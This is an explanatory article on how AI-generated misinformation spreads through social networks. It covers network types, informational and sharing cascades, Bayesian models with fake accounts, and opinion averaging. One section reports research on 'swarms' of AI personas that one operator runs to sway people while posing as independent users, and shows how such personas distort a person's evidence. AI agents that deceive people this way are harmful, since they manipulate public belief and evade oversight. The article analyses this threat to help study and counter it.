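# How AI-generated misinformation spreads through social networks, and what network structure changes

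## Networks, false content and two meanings of "cascade"

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Researchers in mathematics, sociology, economics and computer science have built models of how rumours spread since the 1960s. Much of this spread now happens on platforms such as Facebook and X, which keep a record of it. Since about 2022, almost anyone has been able to make false content with a generative model (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request). Misinformation produced by such a model is AI-generated falsehood. How far it spreads and how many people believe it depend partly on the content and partly on the topology of the network, which is the pattern of who is linked to whom.

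### A network of seven people

Suppose seven people in one town use the same social platform. Maya, Noor and Omar work at the hospital and all follow one another. Rosa, Sam and Tariq play for the football club and also follow one another. Omar and Rosa are neighbours and follow each other. Priya presents the morning show on local radio. The other six follow her, and she follows nobody.

Each person is a node, and each follow is a directed link. Posts travel in the opposite direction, from the followed account to the follower. Maya follows Priya, so she gets Priya's posts, but Priya doesn't get hers. Facebook friendships have no direction, so posts can travel both ways. A node's degree is its number of links, and in a directed network it is useful to count followers and follows separately. Omar has three followers and follows four people, while Priya has six followers and follows no one. Priya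 is a hub, an account with far more links than most.

The figures in this paragraph cover the six people other than Priya. A person's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among their contacts that are linked to each other. Maya's two contacts follow each other, so hers is 1. Omar's three contacts form three pairs, and only Maya and Noor are linked, so his is 1/3. Path length is the smallest number of steps between two people. A story that Maya posts needs three steps to reach Tariq, and Omar and Rosa both have to reshare it on the way. The average path length across all fifteen pairs is 1.8. Priya doesn't shorten any of these paths, because she follows nobody. If she followed Maya, Maya's story could reach Tariq in two steps.

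Homophily is the tendency of people to form links with others like them. Six of the seven two-way links here join colleagues or teammates, although only six of the fifteen possible pairs are colleagues or teammates. A rumour that starts with Sam therefore has only one route into the hospital, while a rumour that starts with Priya reaches everybody at once.

### The standard types

Researchers seldom have a complete map of a real network, so they try their models on artificial ones that isolate a feature or two.

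In a regular lattice, everyone has the same number of links, all to near neighbours. The usual example is a ring of N people, each linked to the K nearest. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* gives its clustering coefficient as C = 3(K − 2) / 4(K − 1), which approaches 3/4 as K grows. With 500 people and 8 links each, C is about 0.64, and the average path is about 32 steps long because a message has to travel round the ring. A random graph has the same number of links but places them at random. For 500 people with 8 links on average, clustering drops to roughly 0.02 and the average path to about 3 steps.

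Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz found in 1998 that a network can be as clustered as a lattice and have paths nearly as short as a random graph's. They started with the ring and moved one end of each link to a random person with a small probability β. *Rewiring the network. What helps an innovation to diffuse?* (2013) shows this for 500 people with 8 links each at β = 0.01. Only about 20 of the 2,000 links move, but these shortcuts cut the average path considerably while most of the local triangles survive, which makes it a small-world network. *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) reports that both properties hold when β is roughly 0.01 to 0.1.

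None of these networks has real hubs, but a scale-free network does. In a scale-free network, the share of people with k links falls off roughly as k^(−γ), with γ often between 2 and 3. At γ = 2.5, accounts with 100 links are about 300 times rarer than accounts with 10, but a platform of millions still has plenty of them. In a random graph with an average of 8 links per person, such accounts practically never occur. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert's model grows a scale-free network by adding people one at a time, with newcomers more likely to link to people who already have many links. Researchers disagree about whether real platforms follow the k^(−γ) formula exactly, but they agree that links are distributed extremely unequally.

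An islands network has several groups, with a high probability of a link within a group and a low probability of one between groups. It models homophily alone, and the hospital and the football club are a small example. A core-periphery network has a small, densely connected core and a large periphery whose members have links to the core but hardly any to one another. Real platforms combine hubs, islands and shortcuts, so a result from one type of artificial network applies to a platform only to the extent that the platform shares the feature that produced the result.

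### Who follows whom, and who sees whom

On most large platforms, people don't see exactly what the accounts they follow post, so the description so far doesn't fully match how posts flow. X (2026) describes its "For You" feed as a mixture of posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a machine-learning system retrieves from other accounts, all ranked by a second model. So there are two networks. The follow network consists of the links people have chosen. The exposure network links one person to another when the second person's feed shows the first person's posts.

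They can differ in both directions. If the platform predicts that Tariq will like Maya's story and puts it in his feed, the distance between them is one step, even though neither has followed anyone new. If it ranks Omar's posts so low that Noor never scrolls down to them, she doesn't see them even though she follows him.

A recommendation algorithm can also change the follow network itself. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small drawing to distinguish recommending posts from recommending contacts. Person A posts something, and A's contacts B and C see it. In content-exposure recommendation, the platform also shows that one post to E, a stranger, but the links don't change. In edge recommendation, such as "people you may know" suggestions, A and G become contacts, and G sees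 everything A posts from then on.

A feed affects which posts people see even without sophisticated ranking. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compares a feed of the newest posts from anyone with a feed restricted to accounts the user follows. When the feed includes everyone, newer posts soon push each post down. In the restricted feed, fewer posts compete for each slot, so many more are shown at least once, each to a smaller audience.

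This makes platform data harder to interpret, because a reshare happens only if the feed shows the post and the user reacts to it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models these as separate stages on Italian Twitter. In the exposure stage, what a user sees depends on what similar users have retweeted and on how often each news outlet or politician posts. In the engagement stage, the user retweets what the feed has shown with a probability that depends on their past retweets of that account. Retweet counts alone don't show which stage a rise came from.

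### Two meanings of "cascade"

Economists and platform researchers both write about "information cascades" and mean different things by it.

The economists' version, the informational cascade, concerns what people infer from each other's choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which it is optimal for one person, or several in a row, to ignore their own private information when choosing. In the paper's example, Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right more often than wrong, and sees the earlier choices but not the earlier hints. Ann follows her hint. Bob makes the same choice as Ann if his hint agrees with it; if it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt, and Carol's hint is unfavourable. She knows that Ann's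 hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Her own hint cancels Ann's, and Bob's tips the balance, so she adopts despite her own hint.

Carol would also have adopted with a favourable hint, so the next person learns nothing from her choice about what she knew. That person faces the same decision Carol did, and so does everyone who follows. After a thousand adoptions, the crowd's confidence still rests on what Ann and Bob knew. This happens even though everyone updates their beliefs correctly by the rules of probability (Bayesian updating).

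Platform researchers use "cascade" to mean a sharing cascade, which is a tree of posts. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), which studies photos on Facebook, defines it as the original post and all the reshares that descend from it. The tree's size is the number of posts in it. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) defines depth as the number of generations, or hops. Structural virality is the average distance between two posts in the tree. If 100 people reshare a post straight from its author, the depth is 1 and the structural virality is about 2. If they reshare it in a single chain, the size is the same, but the depth is 100 and the structural virality is 34. Definitions vary between studies, as *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) notes, so two papers' cascade sizes may not be comparable.

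Neither kind of cascade implies the other. A tourist who ignores a guidebook's advice and picks a full restaurant over an empty one may be in an informational cascade without having shared anything. Ten thousand people who reshare a flood warning after looking out of their own windows create a large sharing cascade without disregarding any evidence. A long chain of reshares of a false story therefore does not alone show that people have stopped thinking for themselves.

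### Reach and absorption

Reach is the number of people who see an item. Absorption is the change in belief that seeing it causes. A person who already believed the item absorbs nothing from it, and neither does a person who reshares it as a joke.

Platforms count posts, views and individuals, but reach refers only to the number of individuals in the audience. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) covers 98 Facebook cascades that generated over 117 million posts and over 4 billion views, and reached over 200 million individuals.

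Reach and absorption differed widely for COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook in early 2021. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study that tested 130 headlines on survey participants, used the results to predict the persuasive effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, and combined the predictions with Facebook's viewing figures. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most damage per view, but they drew only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views, about 8 million. One Chicago Tribune headline drew 54.9 million. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that this headline said a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination and that the authorities were looking into why. Nothing in it was false, so fact-checkers had no reason to flag it. The flagged stories were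 therefore high on absorption and low on reach, although the study measured intentions to get vaccinated, which are a stand-in for belief. An obviously fake picture of a politician could show the opposite pattern, amusing 50 million people without convincing any of them.

An item can have high reach and low absorption, or the reverse, because the two have different causes. Reach depends on who posts the item and how the feed handles it, while absorption depends on what readers already think and whom they trust. The total effect on belief is reach multiplied by average absorption. An item that 50 million people see and that changes one mind in 10,000 changes 5,000 minds. An item that is a hundred times as persuasive, changing one mind in 100, changes only 1,000 if 100,000 people see it.

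### What generative AI could change

AI may increase the number of false items by making them cheaper to produce. This would mean more starting posts in a model of spreading, and a larger share of false signals among those a person receives in a model of belief. Neither guarantees more reach, and fake articles that nobody opens don't change beliefs. *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical essay on AI and elections, stresses how hard it is to get through to a target audience that already has far more to read than it can use.

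The items could also become more convincing, which would increase absorption, the change in belief per exposure. Or they could become more shareable, which would increase reach because people who see them are more likely to pass them on. A funny fake can be more shareable without being more convincing.

The remaining possibility is that one operator controls more accounts, which changes the network itself by adding nodes and links. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe "swarms" of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied voices, adapt to the responses they get and need little human oversight. They argue that one operator could run thousands of such personas. Suppose three personas join the football club's online circle and Tariq follows them back. He used to hear from Rosa, Sam and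 Priya, and now he hears from six accounts. Half of them belong to one operator, but to him they look like three independent people.

The effect on Tariq depends on how he makes up his mind. If he averages his contacts' opinions (DeGroot averaging), each persona he listens to increases the operator's share of his next opinion. If he acts only once several contacts have acted (complex contagion), the personas can help make up the number he needs. If he infers what others know from what they do, as Carol did, he counts one source three times. Personas that no real person follows have none of these effects directly, although their likes may still push a post up in other people's feeds and so alter the exposure network. How much of this already happens is uncertain. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of such swarms are emerging, but there is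 no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for people. Simulations with bots or language-model agents can drop some of the simplifications, but the agents may not behave like people. Experiments that place volunteers in assigned networks can show that network structure caused a difference, but they usually involve small groups and artificial tasks. Experiments that show people false items measure absorption, but they cannot measure reach because they force the exposure. Platform records capture reshares well, reach only partly, and belief not at all. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) points to limited data access and the difficulty of establishing who saw a false item. Experiments on live platforms can identify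 causes in real conditions, but they typically measure users one at a time, and Pisani and colleagues warn that they can therefore miss changes in the network as a whole.

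## Models in which people reason by Bayes' rule

Ann, Bob and Carol, who decided in turn whether to adopt something, were Bayesian learners. Bayesian learners in a model update their beliefs by the rules of probability, given what they think produced the evidence. Nobody in such a model is gullible or inattentive. If false content can still mislead the group, teaching people to reason more carefully won't be enough to stop it.

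The basic version assumes that everyone sees every earlier choice, so reach is complete and the open question is what people come to believe and do.

### One person after another

The sequential model dates from Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), which reached the same conclusion independently. People in Banerjee's model choose from a continuous range of options, while the simplest version by Bikhchandani and colleagues has only two options, so it is easier to follow.

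This model adds numbers to the example of Ann, Bob and Carol. Before anyone receives a hint, a story is equally likely to be true or false. People decide whether to endorse it in an order that everyone knows. Each private hint is correct with probability p, which is greater than 1/2.

If p = 0.7, one favourable hint moves the odds that the story is true from 1:1 to 7:3. Each further favourable hint multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each unfavourable one divides them by 7/3. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of favourable hints minus the number of unfavourable ones. A lead of one makes the story 70% likely to be true, and a lead of two makes it 84.5% likely.

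If people follow their own hint when the evidence is exactly balanced, the opening choices all reveal the hints behind them, and later people can work out the lead by counting. Choices stop revealing hints once the lead reaches two. An unfavourable hint then only cuts the lead to one, so the next person says yes whatever their own hint, as Carol did. The lead therefore stays at two for everyone after them, and the informational cascade never ends.

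If the story is false, each revealing choice is a yes with probability 0.3 and a no with probability 0.7. Two yeses at the start (probability 0.09) begin a wrong cascade, and two noes (0.49) begin a correct one. A yes and a no cancel out, so the next person decides as the first did. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues instead break ties with a coin toss, which raises the chance to 24.7% because the second yes may then result only from the toss.

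If the same people could pool their hints, the majority of 101 such hints would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The group has the information it needs, but after the first few people, people's choices no longer reveal their hints.

Even after a million people have endorsed the story, a person who knows how the cascade arose should still give it only an 84.5% chance of being true. People in the model therefore all act the same way while holding fairly moderate beliefs, and anyone who judged how strongly they believe the story by counting endorsements would greatly overestimate it.

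A cascade is fragile because the people in it are only moderately sure of their beliefs. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public announcement can break a cascade of any length, even if it is slightly less informative than one person's private hint. In their calculation for 1,000 people whose hints are each right 75% of the time, the group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time without announcements. When hints of the same accuracy occasionally become public, an average of one announcement per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

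That is encouraging for fact-checkers, with two qualifications. Vague information released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because the early choices then reveal less to those who follow. The fragility also applies only to people who conform because of what they infer from others. When people conform because they enjoy it or fear punishment, a larger crowd is harder to shift.

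If the first person in the queue has a slightly more accurate hint than everyone else, the second person defers to them and so does everyone after, so the whole queue's choice rests on a single hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that anyone promoting something useful, such as better sanitation in a village, should start by persuading community leaders. The same advice would help someone promoting a falsehood. At p = 0.7, if two people planted at the head of the queue say yes, everyone after them will also say yes, provided nobody suspects them.

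### Fake accounts that always say yes

People on a platform often suspect that some accounts are fake, and *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) analyzes how that suspicion affects what happens. In the model, accounts act one after another. Each is fake with probability ε, and a fake account says yes whatever the truth. Everyone knows ε but not which accounts are fake. The paper's example is a seller who plants purchases of a poor product, but the model would fit AI personas that all endorse one false story equally well.

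A no keeps its full value as evidence, because only an honest person says no. A yes is worth less. Before any cascade starts, a true story gets a yes with probability a = p + (1 − p)ε. A false story gets a no with probability b = p(1 − ε), and so a yes with probability 1 − b. The weight of a yes relative to a no is

η = log(a / (1 − b)) / log(p / (1 − p)).

With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, a is 0.73 and 1 − b is 0.37, so η is about 0.80. People keep a running score, h = η × (number of yeses) − (number of noes). A yes-cascade starts when h rises above 1, and a no-cascade starts when it drops below −1.

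As ε grows, η shrinks, and at certain points a yes-cascade starts to require a longer run of yeses. From a score of zero, r yeses in a row stop being enough when η falls to 1/r. Writing α for p / (1 − p), this happens at

ε_r = (α − α^(1/r)) / (α^(1/r + 1) − 1).

For p = 0.7, two yeses stop being enough at ε = 0.314, and three stop being enough at ε = 0.481.

Counterintuitively, a tiny share of fakes lowers the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5% to 13.8%. With fakes present, one yes and one no leave the score slightly below zero instead of at zero. One more no then starts a no-cascade, while a yes-cascade still takes two more yeses in a row. From that score, the chance of an eventual yes-cascade is 0.09 / 0.79, or 11.4%. The total chance of a wrong cascade is the 9% chance of two opening yeses plus the 42% chance of one yes and one no multiplied by 11.4%, which comes to 13.8%.

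The same suspicion hurts true stories more than false ones. Poojary and Berry's formula gives a 24.9% chance that a group wrongly rejects a true story when there is a trace of fakes, up from 15.5% without them. If true and false stories are equally common, the group makes more mistakes overall. This might suit an operator who wants people to believe nothing.

The false story's chance of winning generally rises as fakes become more common, but it drops at certain thresholds. It reaches about 36.5% just below ε = 0.314. Just above that point, people need three yeses in a row instead of two, and the chance drops to about 21.5%. It then rises until the next threshold, where it drops again. When nearly every account is fake, each yes carries almost no information, but there are very many of them, and the chance approaches about 34.2%. With very weak hints, this limit rises to about 58%, so the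 wrong outcome becomes more likely than the right one.

A sharp drop at 31.4% should not be expected on a real platform, because the model's sharp drops come from hints that all have the same strength. Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, found that the drops also shrink when a second set of fakes always says no. If these make up a share β of the accounts, every threshold is multiplied by 1 − β, and the false story does worse for most values of ε. A rival campaign of fakes can partly cancel the original one, although it would presumably hurt true stories too.

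### When people don't know about the fakes

All of these results require people to know ε. Poojary and Berry don't cover people who think that every account is honest, so the figures for that case are an extension of their model and not a result of theirs. People now apply the no-fakes rule and join in once either side leads by two. A false story gets a yes with probability p_f = 0.3 + 0.7ε, and the chance of a wrong cascade is

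p_f² / (p_f² + (1 − p_f)²).

At ε = 0.1, p_f is 0.37 and the chance is about 25.6%, compared with 22.0% if people know about the fakes. (The calculation needs one convention. In a run of noes, a stray yes from a fake would puzzle anyone who believed there were no fakes, and the formula assumes that they ignore it. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat unexpected choices similarly.)

The table gives the chance of a wrong cascade on a false story when p = 0.7.

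| Share of fakes, ε | Yeses in a row needed from a zero score, if people know ε | Chance if people know ε | Chance if people assume no fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| just above 0 | 2 | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| just below 0.314 | 2 | 36.5% | 54.0% |
| just above 0.314 | 3 | 21.5% | 54.0% |
| just below 0.481 | 3 | 35.9% | 75.4% |
| just above 0.481 | 4 | 25.0% | 75.4% |
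| close to 1 | no limit | 34.2% | close to 100% |

When people know the share of fakes, the false story's chance of winning stays below 37% at every value of ε. When they don't, the false story becomes more likely to win than to lose at about ε = 0.29, and its chances keep rising as ε increases. The paradoxical result that more fakes can backfire therefore holds only when people know how many there are. Whether people discount for fake accounts by the right amount matters more than how many fake accounts there are.

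This gives some support to telling the public how common fake accounts are, which doesn't require identifying any of them. It doesn't support a general warning to be suspicious, because people who overestimate ε give too little weight to every genuine yes, which hurts true stories.

### From a queue to a network

Nobody on a platform sees every earlier choice. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008; journal version 2011) models people who still decide one at a time, but each sees the choices of only some earlier people, selected at random. Everyone knows the selection probabilities, and each person knows the identity of the people they see. Learning here means that the probability of a correct choice approaches 1 as the queue gets longer.

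Whether the group learns depends partly on how strong the hints can be. Hints are bounded if there is a limit on their strength, as with the 70% hints above. They are unbounded if a few people get hints that are arbitrarily close to certain. If hints are unbounded and people keep seeing reasonably recent choices, the group always learns.

The case in which each person sees just one predecessor shows why. Each person can do at least as well as their predecessor by copying. Occasionally they have a hint strong enough to justify doing the opposite, and then they do better. The next person improves on this record in the same way, and the gains continue until errors disappear. The proof by Acemoglu and colleagues extends this argument to people who see several others.

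With bounded hints, the improvements run out and the group usually gets stuck, as it does in the basic model. This happens whether each person sees all the earlier choices, at most one, or a limited number of recent ones. But suppose the 100th person has a 1 in 100 chance of seeing nobody, the 1,000th a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on, while everyone else sees all the earlier choices. The group then learns even with bounded hints, because the isolated people have to use their own hints, which keeps adding fresh information, and they become rare enough that their mistakes stop mattering. A few people who make up their minds before looking at the replies therefore help everyone else.

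AI-generated falsehoods could make decisive hints rarer. A clear video used to be nearly decisive evidence about an event. If people can no longer tell real videos from synthetic ones, that stops being true, and the bounded case becomes the better description. Acemoglu and colleagues regard the choice between the two cases as partly an empirical question and don't try to settle it.

Network structure can also block learning. A finite group is excessively influential if an unlimited number of later people have a chance of seeing only its members, and that chance does not shrink toward zero. The simplest example is a network in which everyone sees only the first ten people. Those ten have only ten hints between them, so later people can never do much better than those hints allow.

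A large audience doesn't by itself make an account excessively influential. If hints are unbounded and everyone sees the radio presenter Priya and one random earlier person, the group still learns. Bayesian learners know that everyone listens to Priya, so they don't count what she said twice when a neighbour repeats it. She blocks learning only if a steady share of people hear from her alone. A hub is more dangerous when people can't tell where their neighbours' opinions came from.

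A small change in the network can decide whether the group learns. In one family of networks, the person in position n sees each predecessor with probability A / (n − 1)^C, where A and C are constants. If C is below 1, the average number of predecessors a person sees keeps growing as the queue gets longer, and with unbounded hints the group learns. If C equals 1, the average stays at A. With A = 3, about 5% of people see nobody however long the queue gets, which keeps the error rate from reaching zero. A 5% minority on its own is a minor problem in practice, so "learning fails" in these theorems can mean anything from a small permanent error to a whole population going wrong.

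Two-way links also help people learn. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, 2012) showed that everyone in a large network eventually gets the right answer if all links run both ways and no exact strength of private belief has a positive probability of occurring. Learning can fail when the second condition doesn't hold, for example when every hint is 70% accurate. Facebook friendships meet the condition on links, but follows on X don't because they can run one way.

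### Small mistakes about other people

In all these networks, people know how everyone else thinks. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) models people who are slightly wrong about that. Each person in a large population gets one private hint, then sees what a random stranger chooses in each period. Choices depend on taste as well as belief. If people know how tastes vary across the population, they learn the truth. If they are even slightly wrong about this, they can all become certain of the same answer, whatever the truth is. The paper's examples of such mistakes include misjudging the share of fake recommenders.

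An example with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. A product's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2. Honest people recommend it if its quality exceeds their personal standard, and standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Fakes, who always recommend it, make up 11% of the population, but everyone thinks they make up 10%. Suppose the initial hints have led everyone to the correct estimate of 0.2. They expect 28% of people to recommend the product (10% fakes, plus a fifth of the other 90%), but they see 28.8%. They attribute the difference to quality and raise their estimate to about 0.209. Honest people then recommend the product slightly more often, so people again see more recommendations than they expected and raise their estimate again.

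Each round shrinks the gap between their estimate and 1 by about 1.1%. After 100 rounds they put the quality at 0.74, and after 400 at 0.99. If people overestimate the fakes by the same one point, their estimate falls instead, reaching zero in about 145 rounds for a product of true quality 0.8. These figures follow the simplified version of the model that Frick and colleagues use to explain their proof, in which everyone sees the whole population's choices in each round. In the full model, people weigh their entire record of meetings, so their beliefs move more slowly but end up in the same place.

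Nothing corrects the drift, because over time people rely less on their own initial hint and more on other people's choices, which depend on the truth only through what those people believe. Frick and colleagues call such learning "decoupled" from the truth. In the long run, beliefs settle wherever the behaviour people expect happens to match the behaviour they observe. This failure is much worse than an ordinary cascade because people end up certain, whereas in a cascade they stay 84.5% confident and know that they might be wrong.

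Under different assumptions, Bohren and Hauser (2021) prove in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* that the group almost surely learns the truth if everyone's picture of the others is approximately right. Their model has two possible states of the world, and whatever people believe, some action remains more common in one state than in the other. This holds, for example, if a few people always act on their own hints. The group's behaviour then keeps providing new information about the world, which stops small misjudgements from building up. When the mistakes are larger, people who forget that others are copying one another can settle on the wrong answer, and people who suspect too much copying can switch back and forth indefinitely. If different people make different mistakes, they can disagree for ever while looking at the same evidence.

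The results disagree because they assume different settings, and the main difference is whether fresh evidence keeps entering the conversation. A false report of a flooded bridge is close to Bohren and Hauser's case, because people keep driving past the bridge. A false claim about a politician's private conversation is closer to Frick and colleagues' case, because almost nobody can check it and everyone relies on other people's reactions. Frick and colleagues also find that a group tolerates some misjudgement when a question has only a few possible answers, but this tolerance shrinks to nothing as the number of possible answers grows. On this account, "Is this photo real?" is a safer question for a crowd than "How dangerous is this vaccine?"

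*Learning about informativeness* (2024) recounts a 2023 finding by Arieli, Babichenko and co-authors that groups whose members slightly underrate the quality of other people's information can do better than groups whose members judge it correctly. This is probably because they keep using their own hints for longer, so their choices stay informative for everyone who chooses after them.

### Misreadings that spread

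People also pass on ways of reading evidence. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, model people who use one network to share how likely they think each hypothesis is and another to share what evidence they would expect to see if it were true. The model is only partly Bayesian, because in each round people first blend their contacts' expectations and beliefs, then apply Bayes' rule to a new observation of their own.

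In the running example, 70% of people have taken a vaccine, and hospitals report that 40% of severe cases are among the vaccinated. If the vaccine were useless, that share would be 70%, so the vaccine works, and it prevents about 71% of severe disease. One community, which has moderate standards, expects 30% of severe cases to be among the vaccinated if the vaccine works and 70% if it doesn't. The other expects 5% if it works and 80% if it doesn't.

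If four of ten severe cases are in vaccinated people, the ten cases together favour the vaccine by about 5.4 to 1 under the moderate standards. Under the demanding standards, they count almost 6 to 1 against it, because each vaccinated case counts 16 to 1 against the vaccine and each unvaccinated case only 4.75 to 1 in its favour. Both communities apply Bayes' rule correctly to correct data, but the one with the demanding standards concludes that an effective vaccine is a failure.

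The outcome when they talk depends on whose expectations spread. Suppose the moderate community has 90% of the influence over beliefs and the demanding one has 90% of the influence over expectations. If the communities share only beliefs, everyone comes to accept that the vaccine works, but if they also share expectations, everyone becomes certain that it doesn't. With the two kinds of influence swapped, sharing expectations leads the population to the right conclusion when it would otherwise have reached the wrong one. Sharing expectations can do harm even if each community initially reads its own data accurately, because one standard can't fit two places where the vaccine works to different degrees.

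No false item circulates in this model. It may explain cases like the Chicago Tribune headline about the doctor who died after vaccination, where the facts were right and the damage came from what readers took them to mean. An AI system that supplied plausible commentary on accurate news could have the same effect, and a fact-checker would find nothing to flag. But the model probably exaggerates how long the effect can last, because the people in it never revise their expectations, however often the hospital figures contradict them. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides name this lack of revision as the model's main limitation.

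### Where platforms differ from the models

The models assume that people know things that a platform user usually can't find out. Experiments can test whether people would reason by Bayes' rule even if they did know these things. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2022) reports experiments that allow for a mixture of Bayesian learners and people who simply average.

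One difficulty is that Carol can discount later choices because she knows who chose before whom, but social network users don't have that information. A user who sees that fifty accounts have shared a story can't tell whether fifty people judged it separately or forty-eight copied the first two, and a ranked feed obscures the order further. Without the order, even a perfect reasoner has to guess how much independent evidence the fifty shares contain.

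Rejections are even harder to observe. People in the sequential model don't strictly need the full history, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, because the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections is enough. Platforms publish likes and shares, but a person who reads a story, doubts it and scrolls on leaves no public trace. This matters most for the fake-agent model, where rejections are the only signal that fake agents can't contaminate and a single rejection can outweigh an adoption. Without visible rejections, much of the protection shown in the third column of the table is lost. Replies and community notes restore some of it, but an operator's accounts can write those too. The people in these models also never decide whether a story is worth passing on. Models of strategic sharing and echo chambers add that decision.

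The sequential and network models also assume that there is one fixed truth and that everyone would want to act on it if they knew it. During a breaking story, the truth may change by the hour. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even the possibility of a change can break a cascade, so real runs of endorsement may be shorter than the basic model implies. The second assumption is a problem for political stories, which some people endorse for reasons unrelated to whether they are true.

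Finally, nobody on a platform knows ε. It differs between topics and from day to day, and an operator can raise it where people expect it to be low. At ε = 0.32, people who know the share of fakes are back in the low part of the curve, just past the drop to 21.5%. People who assume that everyone is honest face a chance of more than 54%. A real audience falls between those figures, depending on how well it estimates ε.

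## Models in which people average their contacts' opinions

Bayesian learners have to work out where everyone else's opinions came from, which is nearly impossible on a platform. People may instead move toward the opinions around them. In the standard model of this, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, people replace their opinion in each round with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. They don't track who copied whom, so a claim that reaches someone by three routes counts three times, even if all three lead back to one person.

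### The averaging rule

Let p(t) be the list of everyone's opinions in round t, each a number from 0 (certain that a story is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). T is a table of weights, and its entry T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. DeGroot averaging is then

p(t + 1) = T p(t).

The weights combine trust with exposure. If the feed never shows Omar's posts to Noor, his opinion has zero weight in her average, however much she trusts him. In every round, people hear all the contacts they listen to, so nobody decides whether to share anything. The model therefore describes how people absorb opinions, and the weights fix in advance whom each opinion can reach.

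Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give two conditions that together lead everyone to the same opinion. First, each person must listen to every other person, either directly or through a chain of people. Second, opinions must not cycle forever, as they do when two people keep swapping opinions because each fully adopts the other's. If the first condition holds, the second is met when at least one person gives some weight to their own current opinion.

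The shared opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions. Each person's share of it is their influence weight, and the list of influence weights, π, is the solution of

π = πT,

scaled to add up to 1. For one person, this means that π_j is the sum of π_i T_ij over everyone who listens to j. Attention from influential people therefore counts for more, which is also the idea behind Google's PageRank.

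If all links run both ways and people weight themselves and each contact equally, a person's influence weight is proportional to their number of contacts plus one. In the town of seven without Priya, Omar and Rosa have 20% each and the other four have 15% each. With Priya included, all six listen to her and she listens to nobody, so her influence weight is 100% and everyone ends up with her opinion.

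### A star and a ring

Suppose that 101 people each average their own opinion with their contacts' opinions, weighting all of them equally. A story is false, and 100 of the people start out certain that it is. The other person starts out certain that it is true, but then averages like everyone else.

In a star, one person at the centre is linked to the other 100, who are not linked to one another. The person at the centre averages 101 opinions, including their own, and everyone else averages two, which makes 301 in total. If the person at the centre starts with the false opinion, their influence weight is 101/301, so everyone ends up giving the story a 34% chance of being true. If someone at the edge starts with it, the figure is 2/301, or 0.7%. On a ring, everyone has two contacts and the same influence weight, so the figure is 1/101, or about 1%, wherever the false opinion starts.

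The star also reaches agreement much faster than the ring. Disagreement halves in about one round in the star, while in the ring each halving eventually takes about 540 rounds. Golub and Jackson point out that speed and accuracy are unrelated in general, and in this example a single person can mislead the star but not the ring.

### When a crowd gets it right

Golub and Jackson mainly ask when a large group will find the truth. In their model, each person's starting opinion is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. They call a crowd wise if its shared opinion approaches the truth as the group grows, and prove that this happens if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. A ring of n people meets this condition because each person's weight is 1/n, but a star does not, because the weight of its centre approaches 1/3 as the group grows.

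With two-way links and equal weights, the condition is that the best-connected person's share of all links shrinks to zero as the network grows. Networks with hubs can meet this condition. In a scale-free network with γ = 2.5, the biggest hub's number of links grows roughly as n^(2/3) and the total number of links grows as n, so the hub's share falls slowly, as n^(−1/3). The network has to become a thousand times larger to cut the share by a factor of ten.

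One-way attention is a bigger problem. A group is prominent if everyone outside it gives it at least a fixed share of their attention, directly or through other people. Golub and Jackson prove that a crowd can't be wise if a prominent group stays small while the crowd grows. Suppose everyone gives Priya a share a of their attention, and she now gives a share δ of hers to them. Solving π = πT gives her an influence weight of a / (a + δ). If a is 10% and δ is 50%, her weight is about 17%, whether her audience is a hundred people or a hundred million. An AI system that everybody consults could be in the same position, as models with an AI aggregator assume.

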